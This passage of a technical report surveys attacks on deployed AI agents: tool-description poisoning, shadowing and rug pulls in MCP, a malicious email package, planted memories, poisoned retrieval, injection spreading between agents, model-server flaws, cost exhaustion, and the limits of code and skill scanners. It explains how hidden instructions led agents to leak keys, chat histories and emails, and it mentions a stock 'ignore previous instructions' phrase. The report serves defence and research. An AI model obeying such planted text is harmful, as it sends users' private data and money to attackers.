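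Whether a call is acceptable can depend on the calls before it. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of network access, which an agent needs for a weather query but shouldn't have just after it has read sensitive local files. The paper's checker for tool calls classified all 20 test scenarios correctly with its full set of rules, but did substantially worse without the rules covering combinations and whether a tool's effects match its stated function. The test is small and uses scenarios the researchers wrote themselves, but it illustrates what checking each call separately misses.

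Repeated permitted calls can also cause harm. Looking up one of a supplier's prices is routine, but an agent that does so a thousand times can copy the price list. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and identified the lack of limits on such accumulation as one of the two main remaining gaps.

### Instructions in tool descriptions

An attacker can also use the tools themselves to attack. Suppose the manufacturer adds another firm's currency converter through MCP. That firm writes the tool's description, which the scaffolding puts in the context before the employee asks for anything.

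Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions. The company, which sells security software for agents, tested one on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It gave the agent a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description included instructions to first read a configuration file and a private login key, then pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument. The agent did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the key.

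The attacker can delay the effect. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the poisoned description makes the model send the whole conversation to the attacker only after the user types a common phrase, such as "thank you". A short trial of the tool would probably not reveal this.

A poisoned description can also change how the model uses somebody else's tool, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. In a second test, Cursor had access to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious one with the tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about where all emails had to go, and the agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. The change appeared only in the arguments of the call. The agent did not need to call the malicious tool for the attack to work. Similarly, the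 description of a currency converter could make the purchasing assistant alter the account number in every payment, even if nobody uses the converter.

A server's owner can change a tool's description after a company has reviewed and approved it, because the server sends the description again each time the agent connects. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. Under the MCP specification, a server that has declared support for change notices "should" notify the agent's software when its list of tools changes, but this is a recommendation, not a requirement. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) found in *Compatibility at a Cost* that the official TypeScript software kit sends this notice and the Python kit does not. They counted only 59 of the specification's 275 clauses as unconditional requirements.

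Even with a stricter specification, the agent's software would still have to compare the descriptions itself, because a malicious server can choose not to send the notice. Invariant Labs recommends that the software store a hash (a short code computed from the text) of each approved description and check it again before every use.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

On 7 April 2025 Invariant Labs combined these techniques in an attack on WhatsApp messages. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected an agent, such as Cursor, to two servers. One is a trusted server that lets the agent read and send WhatsApp messages, and the other belongs to the attacker and offers a tool that returns a random fact of the day.

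When the user installs and approves the fact tool, its description is harmless. On the second launch, the server supplies a different description without notifying the user. The new description contains a false technical rule that the WhatsApp tool must send messages to a particular phone number, with the user's earlier messages attached. The next time the user asks for a message to be sent, the agent sends the chat history to the attacker through WhatsApp. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't prevent this, because the agent works with messages that the user can already read.

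The agent still asked for approval before sending the message, but the dialog was misleading. It showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people could check from memory. The message looked like a short greeting because the stolen history came after a long run of spaces, and users had to scroll right to see it. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have helped either, because the agent never called the server's tool and the attack depended only on the tool's description in the agent's context.

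Two days later Invariant Labs added a version that needed no malicious server. The attacker needed only the user's phone number to send an ordinary WhatsApp message containing the injection. The agent read the message when it listed recent chats, and later leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack harder because they first had to make the text imitate the end of a message record. They also suspected that models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. They demonstrated the attack on their own set-up and reported no success rate, and there are no known victims.

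### The postmark-mcp package

A real attack followed in September 2025, using a simpler method. Someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package let AI agents send email through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. According to Koi, the security firm that discovered the attack, the author had copied the code from Postmark's own public project. Fifteen versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the author controlled.

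Postmark confirmed this account and said that it had no part in the package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. The author deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove copies that people had already installed.

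The extent of the damage is unclear. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 20% were in active use. From this it estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day from about 300 organisations. ThaiCERT gives just over 1,643 downloads before the removal, which is only slightly more than one week's downloads at Koi's rate. Neither figure measures how many people sent real email through the malicious version. Koi's estimate also calls for some caution because the company sells a product that detects such packages.

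The agent chose the right tool and gave it the right arguments, and nobody manipulated the model. The tool also did something that appeared in neither the call nor the description. A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have sent the same emails. As in the WhatsApp demonstration, the tool was approved on the basis of harmless behaviour and then changed.

### How often agents accept poisoned tools

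*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of poisoned descriptions with published details. The researchers collected 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers and wrote malicious descriptions to place beside them. An attack counted as successful only if the model called one of the legitimate tools in response and did the harm that way. The paper reports 1,348 cases, but its table of attack types adds up to 1,497.

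Two studies from 2026 used fewer cases. *When the Manual Lies* ran poisoned tools in an isolated environment and also recorded whether the agent completed the user's own request. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* tested WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser, and distinguished attacks that depend mainly on the wording of a tool's description from attacks on weaknesses in the protocol.

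| Test | Models | Cases | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 model settings | 1,348, with 353 real tools | Average 36.5%; o1-mini 72.8%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.3%; Qwen3-14B without reasoning 5.1% |
| *When the Manual Lies* | Eight, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | 32, five runs each | Leaking sensitive information 80% to 100%; running commands 15% to 98% |
| *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, wording of descriptions | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Five attacks, four tasks | Average for each attack 0% to 59% |
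| The same study, protocol weaknesses | The same three | Two attacks, four tasks | Averages 94% and 100% |

Wang and colleagues found that attacks that changed an argument of a call the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7% on average. They suggest that models find such changes harder to notice because the call itself fits the request. A poisoned currency converter would alter the purchasing assistant's payments in this way. Models rarely refused explicitly. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the planted text.

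Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to attack, which they attribute to better instruction-following. Turning on reasoning raised the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. The WebMCP results suggest that more capable models need not be easier to attack. Attacks through wording succeeded up to 18 percentage points less often, on average, against the newer models than against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none succeeded more often. The improvement was uneven, with one attack succeeding in 78% of trials against GPT-5.4 and 38% against Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks on the protocol worked about as well against the newer models as against the older ones, presumably because they depend less on how the model interprets a text.

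The software around the model matters too. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested seven products with four poisoned tools in November 2025. Cursor failed all four tests. In the test involving sensitive files, Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue refused to read them, but the refusal came from the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, not from a check in the product. Cline still ran a script from the internet when another tool's description told it to. None of the seven products systematically scanned a tool's description before accepting it.

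The models may be less resistant to this attack than these refusals suggest. The tool in the file-reading test was nearly identical to one Invariant Labs had published seven months earlier, so model developers had time to train against it. All the models in the table are older than Opus 5, which has much lower rates on other kinds of injection. Those lower rates may or may not carry over to tool descriptions.

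Users would have had little reason to suspect most of these attacks, because the agents usually still completed the user's request. In *When the Manual Lies*, they did so in 81% to 100% of runs across three categories of attack, including categories where nearly every attack succeeded.

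## Attacks on memory, retrieved data and model servers

The bank-details attack has to succeed within one session, while the attacker's email is still in the context. Runtime manipulation, which changes what a deployed system does by altering its memory, retrieved data, tool descriptions or serving software while it is in use, can last longer. One example is a tool description that changes after approval. The other kinds either continue after the request that started them or bypass the conversation altogether.

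### How a planted memory persists

A language model keeps nothing between sessions, so an agent's memory is ordinary storage that other software writes to and reads from. In some products the model decides what to save and calls a memory tool. In others a separate program, usually built on another language model, reads the transcript afterwards and extracts what seems worth keeping. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on memory, write the cycle as two operations:

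cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ) and Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

At the start of session t, the retrieval step ρ selects the memory entries cₜ that are relevant to the user's request xₜ. At the end, the update step U revises the memory using the session record τₜ. That record includes tool results, and therefore text that outsiders wrote.

Suppose the purchasing assistant reads an email in which an attacker claims that the packaging supplier has changed banks and that finance has confirmed the new account by telephone. The employee only wanted a delivery date, so the assistant makes no payment and nothing looks wrong. But at the end of the session, the scaffolding saves a note that the packaging supplier has a new account, confirmed by telephone. When a genuine invoice arrives a month later, the assistant loads the note, updates the account in the supplier record and prepares the payment.

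By then the attacker's email is no longer in the context, and the note does not record who supplied the information. Anyone investigating the payment would find a legitimate invoice and request, and a note that the company's own software wrote.

### A demonstration on Amazon Bedrock

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) demonstrates this kind of attack. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Amazon's agent-building service, Bedrock Agents, with the default memory settings. When a session ends, a model summarises the user's goals and the assistant's actions. The service adds this summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions, and developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

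In the demonstration, the victim asked the assistant to read a web page that contained hidden text. The text imitated the markers around the conversation in the summariser's input, so the summariser treated part of the page as its own instructions and copied the attacker's commands into the summary. The assistant's answer to the victim looked normal because the hidden text targeted the summariser. In a later session, the assistant used its web tool to send the conversation to the attacker's server.

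Unit 42 ran the demonstration with Bedrock's optional filter for prompt attacks switched off, so it shows that the attack works on a minimally protected agent, but not how well it would work on a protected one. Amazon replied that switching the filter on provides effective protection. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells competing protection.

Some businesses already try to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to influence an assistant's memory. Clicking a button labelled "Summarize with AI" opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The count covers attempts, and Microsoft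 says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

### How often planted memories take effect

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured three stages separately: whether the system saved a false memory from a document, whether it retrieved the memory in a later session, and whether the memory then changed what the assistant did. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the results on six models were:

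- Saved, when the model controlled its own memory: from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4.
- Retrieved, when the later request was on a related subject: 94% to 98%.
- Used, once retrieved: 60% to 89%.

The attack succeeded at all three stages in 3.0% to 66.0% of cases, depending on the model. The models differed most in what they saved. Even Sonnet 4.6, which rarely saved a planted memory of this kind, acted on 60% of those it retrieved for a related request. When the later request was unrelated, the success rate across all three stages fell to between 0% and 5%. An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask about, which is easy if the user works in a purchasing department.

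The researchers also tried attacks by hand on the public websites. They planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT and Claude, but they had picked attacks that had already worked, so these results are weak evidence of how often the average attack succeeds.

*MemoryDojo* varies the memory software instead. Yang and colleagues placed one malicious text in one tool result, then let the agent carry on with a sequence of ordinary tasks. The table gives their results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems, before any tuning of the attack.

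| Memory system | Text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Attack succeeded, once retrieved | Attack succeeded, all later tasks | Sequences with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

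Every row uses the same model, but the attack succeeded almost three times as often with A-MEM as with Graphiti. Graphiti stored the malicious text nearly every time, but it answers searches with short facts about how things are related. In one run that the researchers inspected, those facts left out the malicious text. Mem0 extracts facts before it stores anything, which may explain why it lost the text more often.

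Tuning the attack to each memory system raised its success rate against Letta from 15.3% to 46.3% of later tasks. A well-filled memory gave some protection. In longer sequences that mixed several kinds of work and began with about 50 harmless conversations in memory, the success rate was zero for Letta and at most 5.3% for the others. Memora had the 5.3% rate, and the attack still succeeded at least once in 45.2% of its sequences.

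Deleting the original entry may not end the attack. When an agent acts on a planted memory, the record of that session describes the action, and the update step can save that description as a new entry. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. A company could reduce the risk by having its agents save and retrieve less, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that the generous saving and retrieval that make agents easier to attack also make them better at long tasks.

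Some published attacks are less practical than they sound. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an earlier attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent.

### Poisoned retrieval

Many companies also let a model search their documents, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose the manufacturer adds a search over contracts and suppliers' product sheets to its purchasing assistant. The software first splits each document into chunks and gives each one an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the retriever embeds the question and returns the chunks with the most similar embeddings, perhaps five, and the scaffolding adds them to the context.

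An attacker who gets a document into the collection still has to succeed twice, because the retriever must return the document and the document must then change the answer:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(steered | retrieved)

If the retriever returns a false product sheet for 30% of questions about packaging, and the sheet changes the answer in 60% of those cases, the attack succeeds for 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of the questions. At 200 packaging questions a month, that is about 36 wrong answers. If the model receives only the top five results, a false sheet that never ranks among them has no effect, however persuasive it is.

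Published results differ a great deal in how they treat the first factor, retrieval. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, put ordinary injection text into 11 standard document collections and found that natural questions never retrieved it, so it could not affect the model. They then added a short prefix, in some cases only ten tokens long, that software had optimised to resemble a particular question. Retrieval rose to nearly 100% with eight embedding models. The attacker only had to add one item to the collection and pay for queries to the embedding model, which cost as little as $0.21 per question.

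PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack of this kind, plants passages that state a false answer. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested it with five passages per question. The attacker's answer replaced the original one for 90 of 100 questions, and in most cases a single passage would have been enough. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes writing such passages to say that the facts have recently changed and that several sources agree. A false notice about a supplier's bank account could easily take the same form.

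These attacks often weaken in real systems. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to software that may cut the planted text in half when it splits a document into chunks, and partly to users, who rarely phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected. Slight rephrasing alone could halve the effectiveness of earlier attacks. A larger collection may also weaken them. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack's success declined as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand.

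But these obstacles mostly stop careless attackers. Hu and colleagues trained a model to write text that survives splitting and rephrasing, and this text was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at producing false answers. Chang and colleagues' optimised prefixes worked in collections of millions of documents. A company that tests its system with a simple published attack could easily overestimate the system's security.

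Agents add to the risk because they search repeatedly. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval by agents, notes that every search is another chance to retrieve planted text. If each search had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of retrieving planted text at least once in ten searches would be about 40%. An attacker may also want to stop the system from answering. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single "blocker" document made a system refuse to answer chosen questions.

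### Spread between agents

Some companies divide the work among several agents. The manufacturer might have one agent that reads mail and writes summaries, and another that prepares payments from those summaries. A stranger's email can still influence the payment agent through the summary, even though that agent never reads the email itself. Summarising might remove an obvious command, but it would probably keep a plain statement that the supplier's account has changed, since a good summary should include that. The payment agent then receives the statement from inside the company, in the format its developer told it to act on.

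Chang and colleagues tested a workflow with several agents in which the user asked for a summary of emails on a common subject. One planted email led GPT-4o to send the user's private login keys to the attacker in over 80% of trials. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well resist such attacks better.

Agents can also affect each other through shared storage, without exchanging messages. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* reports a finding Unit 42 published in April 2026 about AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. AgentCore's starter toolkit automatically created permissions so broad that any agent could read and poison the memory of every other agent in the account. Amazon replied that nobody should use these automatic permissions in production. Excessive permissions are an ordinary access-control mistake, but here they would let one manipulated agent manipulate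 the rest.

How widely an injection spreads depends on how many agents each affected agent passes it to, and how likely each recipient is to follow it and pass it on. If these are n and p, each affected agent produces n × p new ones on average. With five recipients and a probability of 30%, the figure is 1.5, and the tenth round of messages would affect about 58 agents in a company with enough of them. With three recipients and the same probability, it is 0.9, and the spread dies out. Modestly improving the model's resistance or reducing the connections between agents can therefore greatly limit the spread.

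### Flaws in model servers, exposed endpoints and stolen keys

A company can rent a model from a provider or run one itself. If the manufacturer hosts an open model to keep its prices confidential, it needs serving software that loads the model, queues requests, runs the computation and returns the tokens. An attacker who takes over this server can read every prompt, change the answers or replace the model, and doesn't have to trick the model to do any of this.

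The flaws that allow this are mostly familiar. For example, a program that rebuilds software objects from a model file or network message may run an attacker's code in the process. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied 446 published flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. They describe the flaws in such agents as ordinary software faults that are more dangerous because the agent can run commands, read files and use stored passwords. A model server usually has less authority than such an agent, but it handles the prompts of all its users.

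*Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) collects incidents from this layer. In March 2026, a group put a credential-stealing program into builds of LiteLLM, which connects applications to many model providers, and Trivy, a security scanner. The stolen Amazon and GitHub credentials could also give access to the victims' AI systems.

Attackers also look for model server endpoints (the network addresses where a server accepts requests) that don't require a login. The security firm Pillar Security set up decoys and recorded about 972 attack sessions a day for 40 days. Because decoys are meant to attract attacks, this figure shows how much interest there is, not how many companies lost money. The sellers behind the campaign offered the access on Telegram and Discord. Using models through stolen credentials at the owner's expense is called LLMjacking.

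### Side channels and copied models

An attacker can also learn about other customers' prompts from a server that is working as designed. To save time, many servers store intermediate results from earlier prompts in a key-value cache. A later prompt with the same beginning then gets its first token sooner. If customers share a cache, an attacker can submit a guess at another customer's prompt and use the delay to judge whether the beginning matches. Lee lists cache leaks between customers among the attacks on serving infrastructure.

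Packet sizes can also leak information. Chat services often send an answer a token or so at a time, and encryption hides the text but not the size and timing of each packet. Someone watching the network could compare the sequence of sizes with sequences typical of certain subjects. They would more likely learn the subject than the wording, but the subject may be enough if, say, the manufacturer's directors are asking about a takeover. Operators can pad packets, send tokens in groups and give each customer a separate cache, with some loss of speed.

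In model extraction, an attacker submits many queries to a model and trains another model on the replies. The new model learns to behave like the original, though the attacker never sees the original's parameters. Lee cites Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer might also reach. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies.

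Extraction would do little harm to a purchasing department that rents its model, but it would do more if the department had trained a model on its own negotiations, because the model's answers could reveal how the company bargains.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Ordinary, or specific to serving a model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in serving software | Coding error or malicious package | Ordinary |
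| Exposed endpoint | Missing login or open network setting | Ordinary |
| Stolen key | Leaked or stolen credential | Ordinary |
| Cache timing | Time saved on repeated prompts | An old technique, applied to a cache that only model servers have |
| Packet sizes | Answers that arrive token by token | An old technique, applied to the way models produce text |
| Model extraction | The answers themselves | Specific |

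Patches, access rules and new keys deal with the ordinary attacks, and most security teams already know how to apply them. Extraction has no equivalent fix because the attacker uses the service as intended. Lee notes that a genuine researcher can look much the same as an attacker.

### Cost exhaustion

Providers usually charge by the token, and an agent sends its whole context to the model at every step. Suppose a task takes 50 model calls, each with 100,000 input tokens, at $4 per million tokens:

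50 × 100,000 = 5,000,000 tokens

5 × $4 = $20 per task

Output tokens cost extra, but some providers discount repeated input. The cost also depends on the model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives prices per million input tokens of $2.50 for GPT-5.4 and $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini. At those prices, the same task would cost $12.50 with GPT-5.4 or $3.75 with GPT-5.4 mini.

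An attacker can raise the company's bill by making the agent make repeated calls. Each call in the $20 example costs 40 cents. An email that keeps the purchasing assistant looking up orders for 1,000 calls would cost the company $400, and 200 such emails would cost it $80,000. The attacker pays almost nothing to send them.

The cost can also grow faster than the number of calls, because every tool result makes the context longer. If the context starts at c tokens and each call adds d, the total input over n calls is

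n × c + d × n(n − 1)/2.

If an agent's first call uses 10,000 tokens and each later call uses 2,000 more than the one before, 50 calls use 2.95 million tokens and cost $11.80 at $4 per million. A hundred calls use 10.9 million tokens and cost $43.60, nearly four times as much. Using several agents multiplies the cost. If one agent hands work to three others and each of those hands work to three more, 13 agents run, and at $20 each the task costs $260.

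Attacks that overload a service are much older than language models, and limits on requests per user help against many of them. Here, though, a single request can start hundreds of model calls, all from the company's own agent with a valid key. A monthly spending cap would limit the loss, but once the attacker's emails had used it up, the purchasing staff would have no assistant until the next month.

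## What code scanning and cloud posture tools find and miss

Some of these attacks depend on an existing mistake, such as a flaw in a model server or an endpoint without a login. Code scanning and cloud posture tools, which most companies already own, can find many of these mistakes. The bank-details attack needs no mistake in the code or cloud settings, so these tools would not detect it.

### How a static analyser works

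The simplest static analysers match patterns in source code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three common analysers. Bandit turns a Python program into a tree of its grammatical parts and checks the tree. Semgrep applies rules that follow the syntax of the source code. Either could report a call to Python's eval function, which runs whatever text it receives as code. CodeQL stores the program in a database and can also trace data from one function to another.

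This kind of tracing, called taint analysis, needs lists of sources, sinks and sanitisers. Sources are the places where untrusted data enters the program, sinks are dangerous operations, and sanitisers are functions that make the data safe. The analyser raises an alert if data can get from a source to a sink without passing a sanitiser. When text from a web form reaches a database command, the form is the source and the command is the sink. If the programmer switches to a parameterised query, the analyser no longer raises the alert.

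In the purchasing assistant, this path runs through a model. Ordinary code adds the supplier's email to the context and later passes the model's output to a tool. Between those steps it calls the model, often on another company's server, where the analyser has no code to follow. Having the model's weights wouldn't help, because every output token can depend on all the text before it, and no line of code connects the account number in the email to the one in the tool call.

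Whoever writes the analyser's rules therefore has to decide whether to treat the model's output as clean or untrusted. If they treat it as clean, the trace ends at the model and the analyser misses every path from an email to a tool. If they treat it as untrusted, the analyser can raise an alert for all five of the assistant's tools, since each takes its arguments from the model. Adding a sanitiser would not justify clearing these alerts, because no function reliably removes instructions from text. The alerts would also be the same for a genuine invoice and a false one, since the analyser examines the program, not a particular run.

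Treating the model's output as untrusted is still a good way to find ordinary flaws inside tools. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) treated the parameters of MCP tools as untrusted input and looked for any that reached a shell command, a web request or a file path without proper checks. They scanned 39,884 open-source repositories of MCP servers, then used software to write prompts meant to make a real agent trigger each suspected flaw. This confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. One was in bytebot, an agent that operates a computer desktop. Its file-writing tool put the file path into a command that ran with administrator rights, so a crafted path could give an attacker full control of the container the agent ran in.

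That is about one confirmed flaw for every 376 repositories, but the count includes only three kinds of flaw, and only those the software triggered. Sun and colleagues also excluded tools designed for privileged operations, such as one meant to run any command. By the same reasoning, the tool that edits supplier records would not count as flawed, because it is supposed to change bank accounts.

### ClawAudit and the advisories of one agent

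In their study of OpenClaw's flaws, Zhang and colleagues also measured how many code scanning could find. They collected the 602 security advisories OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they could not find the change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because the affected files contained no code the tools could scan, which left 446.

They then wrote a set of rules for agents, called ClawAudit, using only the 229 advisories from before April. They tested it on the 217 later ones, which they collected after finishing the rules and used only once, so they could not tune the rules to the test. They compared it with the standard rules of two widely used analysers, Semgrep (about 2,815 rules) and CodeQL (104 queries). ClawAudit added 47 rules to Semgrep and 30 queries to CodeQL.

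| Analyser | Found with standard rules | Found with ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

With their standard rules, the two analysers together found only 68 of the 217 flaws. Zhang and colleagues explain that these rules target conventional web applications, whereas an agent opens shells, loads add-ons and fetches web addresses that a model supplies. Of the full set of 446 advisories, 15 concerned symbolic links, files that point to other files and can lead a program outside its permitted folder. Semgrep's standard rules found none of these 15, while ClawAudit's rules found 13.

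The absolute figures are probably too high, because an advisory counted as found if the analyser reported anything in a file that the fix later changed, even an unrelated problem. This scoring also favours rules that produce many alerts, since some will be in the right file by chance. Part of ClawAudit's improvement may therefore be due to chance, though the results for symbolic links suggest that much of it is real.

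The number of alerts is a practical problem too. When the researchers ran ClawAudit on the current version of OpenClaw, which has 16,433 files, it produced 3,473 alerts in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL. They checked 25 from each by hand and found that three in each sample, or 12%, were correct. They counted an alert as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule described, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. At five minutes per alert, one person would need about 290 hours to check the Semgrep alerts alone. All six correct alerts came from narrow rules, so a company could start with those, although 50 alerts are too few to rank the rules reliably.

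Much of the risk in agents therefore comes from flaws in ordinary code, which better rules can find. The most common flaw in the 446 advisories was authorisation bypass, with 77 cases, followed by path traversal with 31 and command injection with 30, all of which security teams have dealt with for decades. Some rules also cover part of the route that prompt injection takes. One OpenClaw flaw put the name of a folder into the system prompt, so anyone who could name a folder could write to the agent's most trusted instructions. An analyser can find the line of code that inserts the name. Zhang and colleagues expect many of their rules to work on other agents but tested them only on OpenClaw.

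The method does not cover failures that depend on the model's judgement, a limit acknowledged in the paper. The rules also worked poorly on code whose correctness depends on what someone intended. ClawAudit found at most half the cases where a list of forbidden items lacked an entry, because an analyser that doesn't know what should be on the list can't distinguish the faulty code from correct code. The purchasing assistant is harder still, because its code can be entirely correct while the attacker chooses the account number it processes.

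Static rules can, however, check that a control exists. Many of ClawAudit's rules look for a dangerous operation without a matching check in the same function. The manufacturer could write a similar rule requiring any function that changes a bank account to call a confirmation step first. The rule would not detect an attack, but it would warn the company if a programmer accidentally removed the step. Someone must first decide that the step is necessary and build it, which is a matter of runtime authorisation.

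Detection rates are also low for software other than agents. Lunghi and colleagues tested Semgrep and Bandit on programs that language models had written for a benchmark called SecEvalPlus. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, largely because many of the weaknesses had no code pattern to match.

### Agent Audit and configuration files

Agent Audit, a second scanner for agents, has a much better published score. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) report in *AGENT AUDIT* that it found 40 of 42 flaws with six false alarms, so 87% of its alerts were correct. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit 11. (Bandit's hits and misses add up to 37, not 42, so its recall isn't comparable with the others'.) However, the test used 22 samples that the researchers had assembled themselves. The 87% can't be compared directly with ClawAudit's 12%, which came from a large working codebase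 where most of the code was harmless.

Agent Audit's configuration checks may be its more useful contribution. It reads the files that specify which MCP servers an agent uses, and reports problems such as access to too many folders, servers from unverified sources and missing authentication. Ten of the 42 flaws concerned MCP configuration, and Semgrep found none of those ten. The configuration checks also produced all six of Agent Audit's false alarms, by flagging safe settings.

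The tool can also connect to a running MCP server, search its tool descriptions for hidden instructions, and compare a configuration with an earlier version. If the firm behind the currency converter changed the converter's description after the manufacturer had approved it, a scan run after the change might detect it. But a malicious server could send a harmless description to the scanner and a different one to the agent.

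Agent Audit treats the model's output as untrusted. It gives an alert inside a tool a starting confidence of 0.90, multiplies this by 0.20 if the tool uses a parameterised query or a similar protection, and hides alerts that score below 0.30. An alert about a tool that edits supplier records through parameterised queries would score 0.18, so the scanner would hide it. That is the right decision about SQL injection, since the attacker's account number can't become a command, but the database would still store the number as the supplier's new account.

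### Skills whose harmful part is prose

Many agents can load skills, which are packages of written instructions for a particular task, often with scripts and settings. Users download them from public catalogues such as skills.sh and ClawHub. If a manufacturer installed a malicious skill for processing invoices, the harmful part could be a plain English sentence telling the agent to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address "for compliance reasons". An analyser that looks for dangerous code would miss that sentence because it isn't code.

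Malicious skills exist, but estimates of how common they are vary. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 98,380 skills that flagged 4,287 as suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious (0.16% of the total). The security firm Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 (1.9%). The two searches used different collections and methods, so the true share remains uncertain.

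Mecca and colleagues built SkillSecurer, a scanner in which a language model reads the whole skill, and compared it with three other scanners. They used 345 skills with planted attacks, 180 made by their own software and 165 from an existing benchmark, Skill-Inject. They counted a detection only if the scanner's report was about the planted part. Some results are ranges because some reports were too vague to judge.

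| Scanner | Model used | Found, of 180 generated | Found, of 165 from Skill-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | None | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | None | 25.0% to 26.1% | 29.7% to 31.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.9% | 78.8% to 79.4% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.9% to 93.9% | 47.3% to 85.5% |
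| SkillSecurer | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |

Without a model, the Cisco scanner found one attack in Skill-Inject, and only because the text contained the stock phrase telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. Detection rates also depend on whether a report must identify the actual attack to count. SkillSpector without a model reported some problem in 80% of the Skill-Inject skills, but it reported the actual attack in fewer than a third of the skills.

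SkillSecurer's perfect score warrants some caution. The researchers chose Sonnet 5 because it did best on Skill-Inject, then reported the final result on the same benchmark. They also made the 180 generated attacks from skills in which SkillSecurer had already found nothing wrong, so no existing problem could affect its results. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, SkillSecurer found 91.7% of the generated attacks and 97.0% of those in Skill-Inject. The large difference between scanning with and without a model is better supported than the ranking of the top scanners, because it appears in both scanners the researchers tested both ways.

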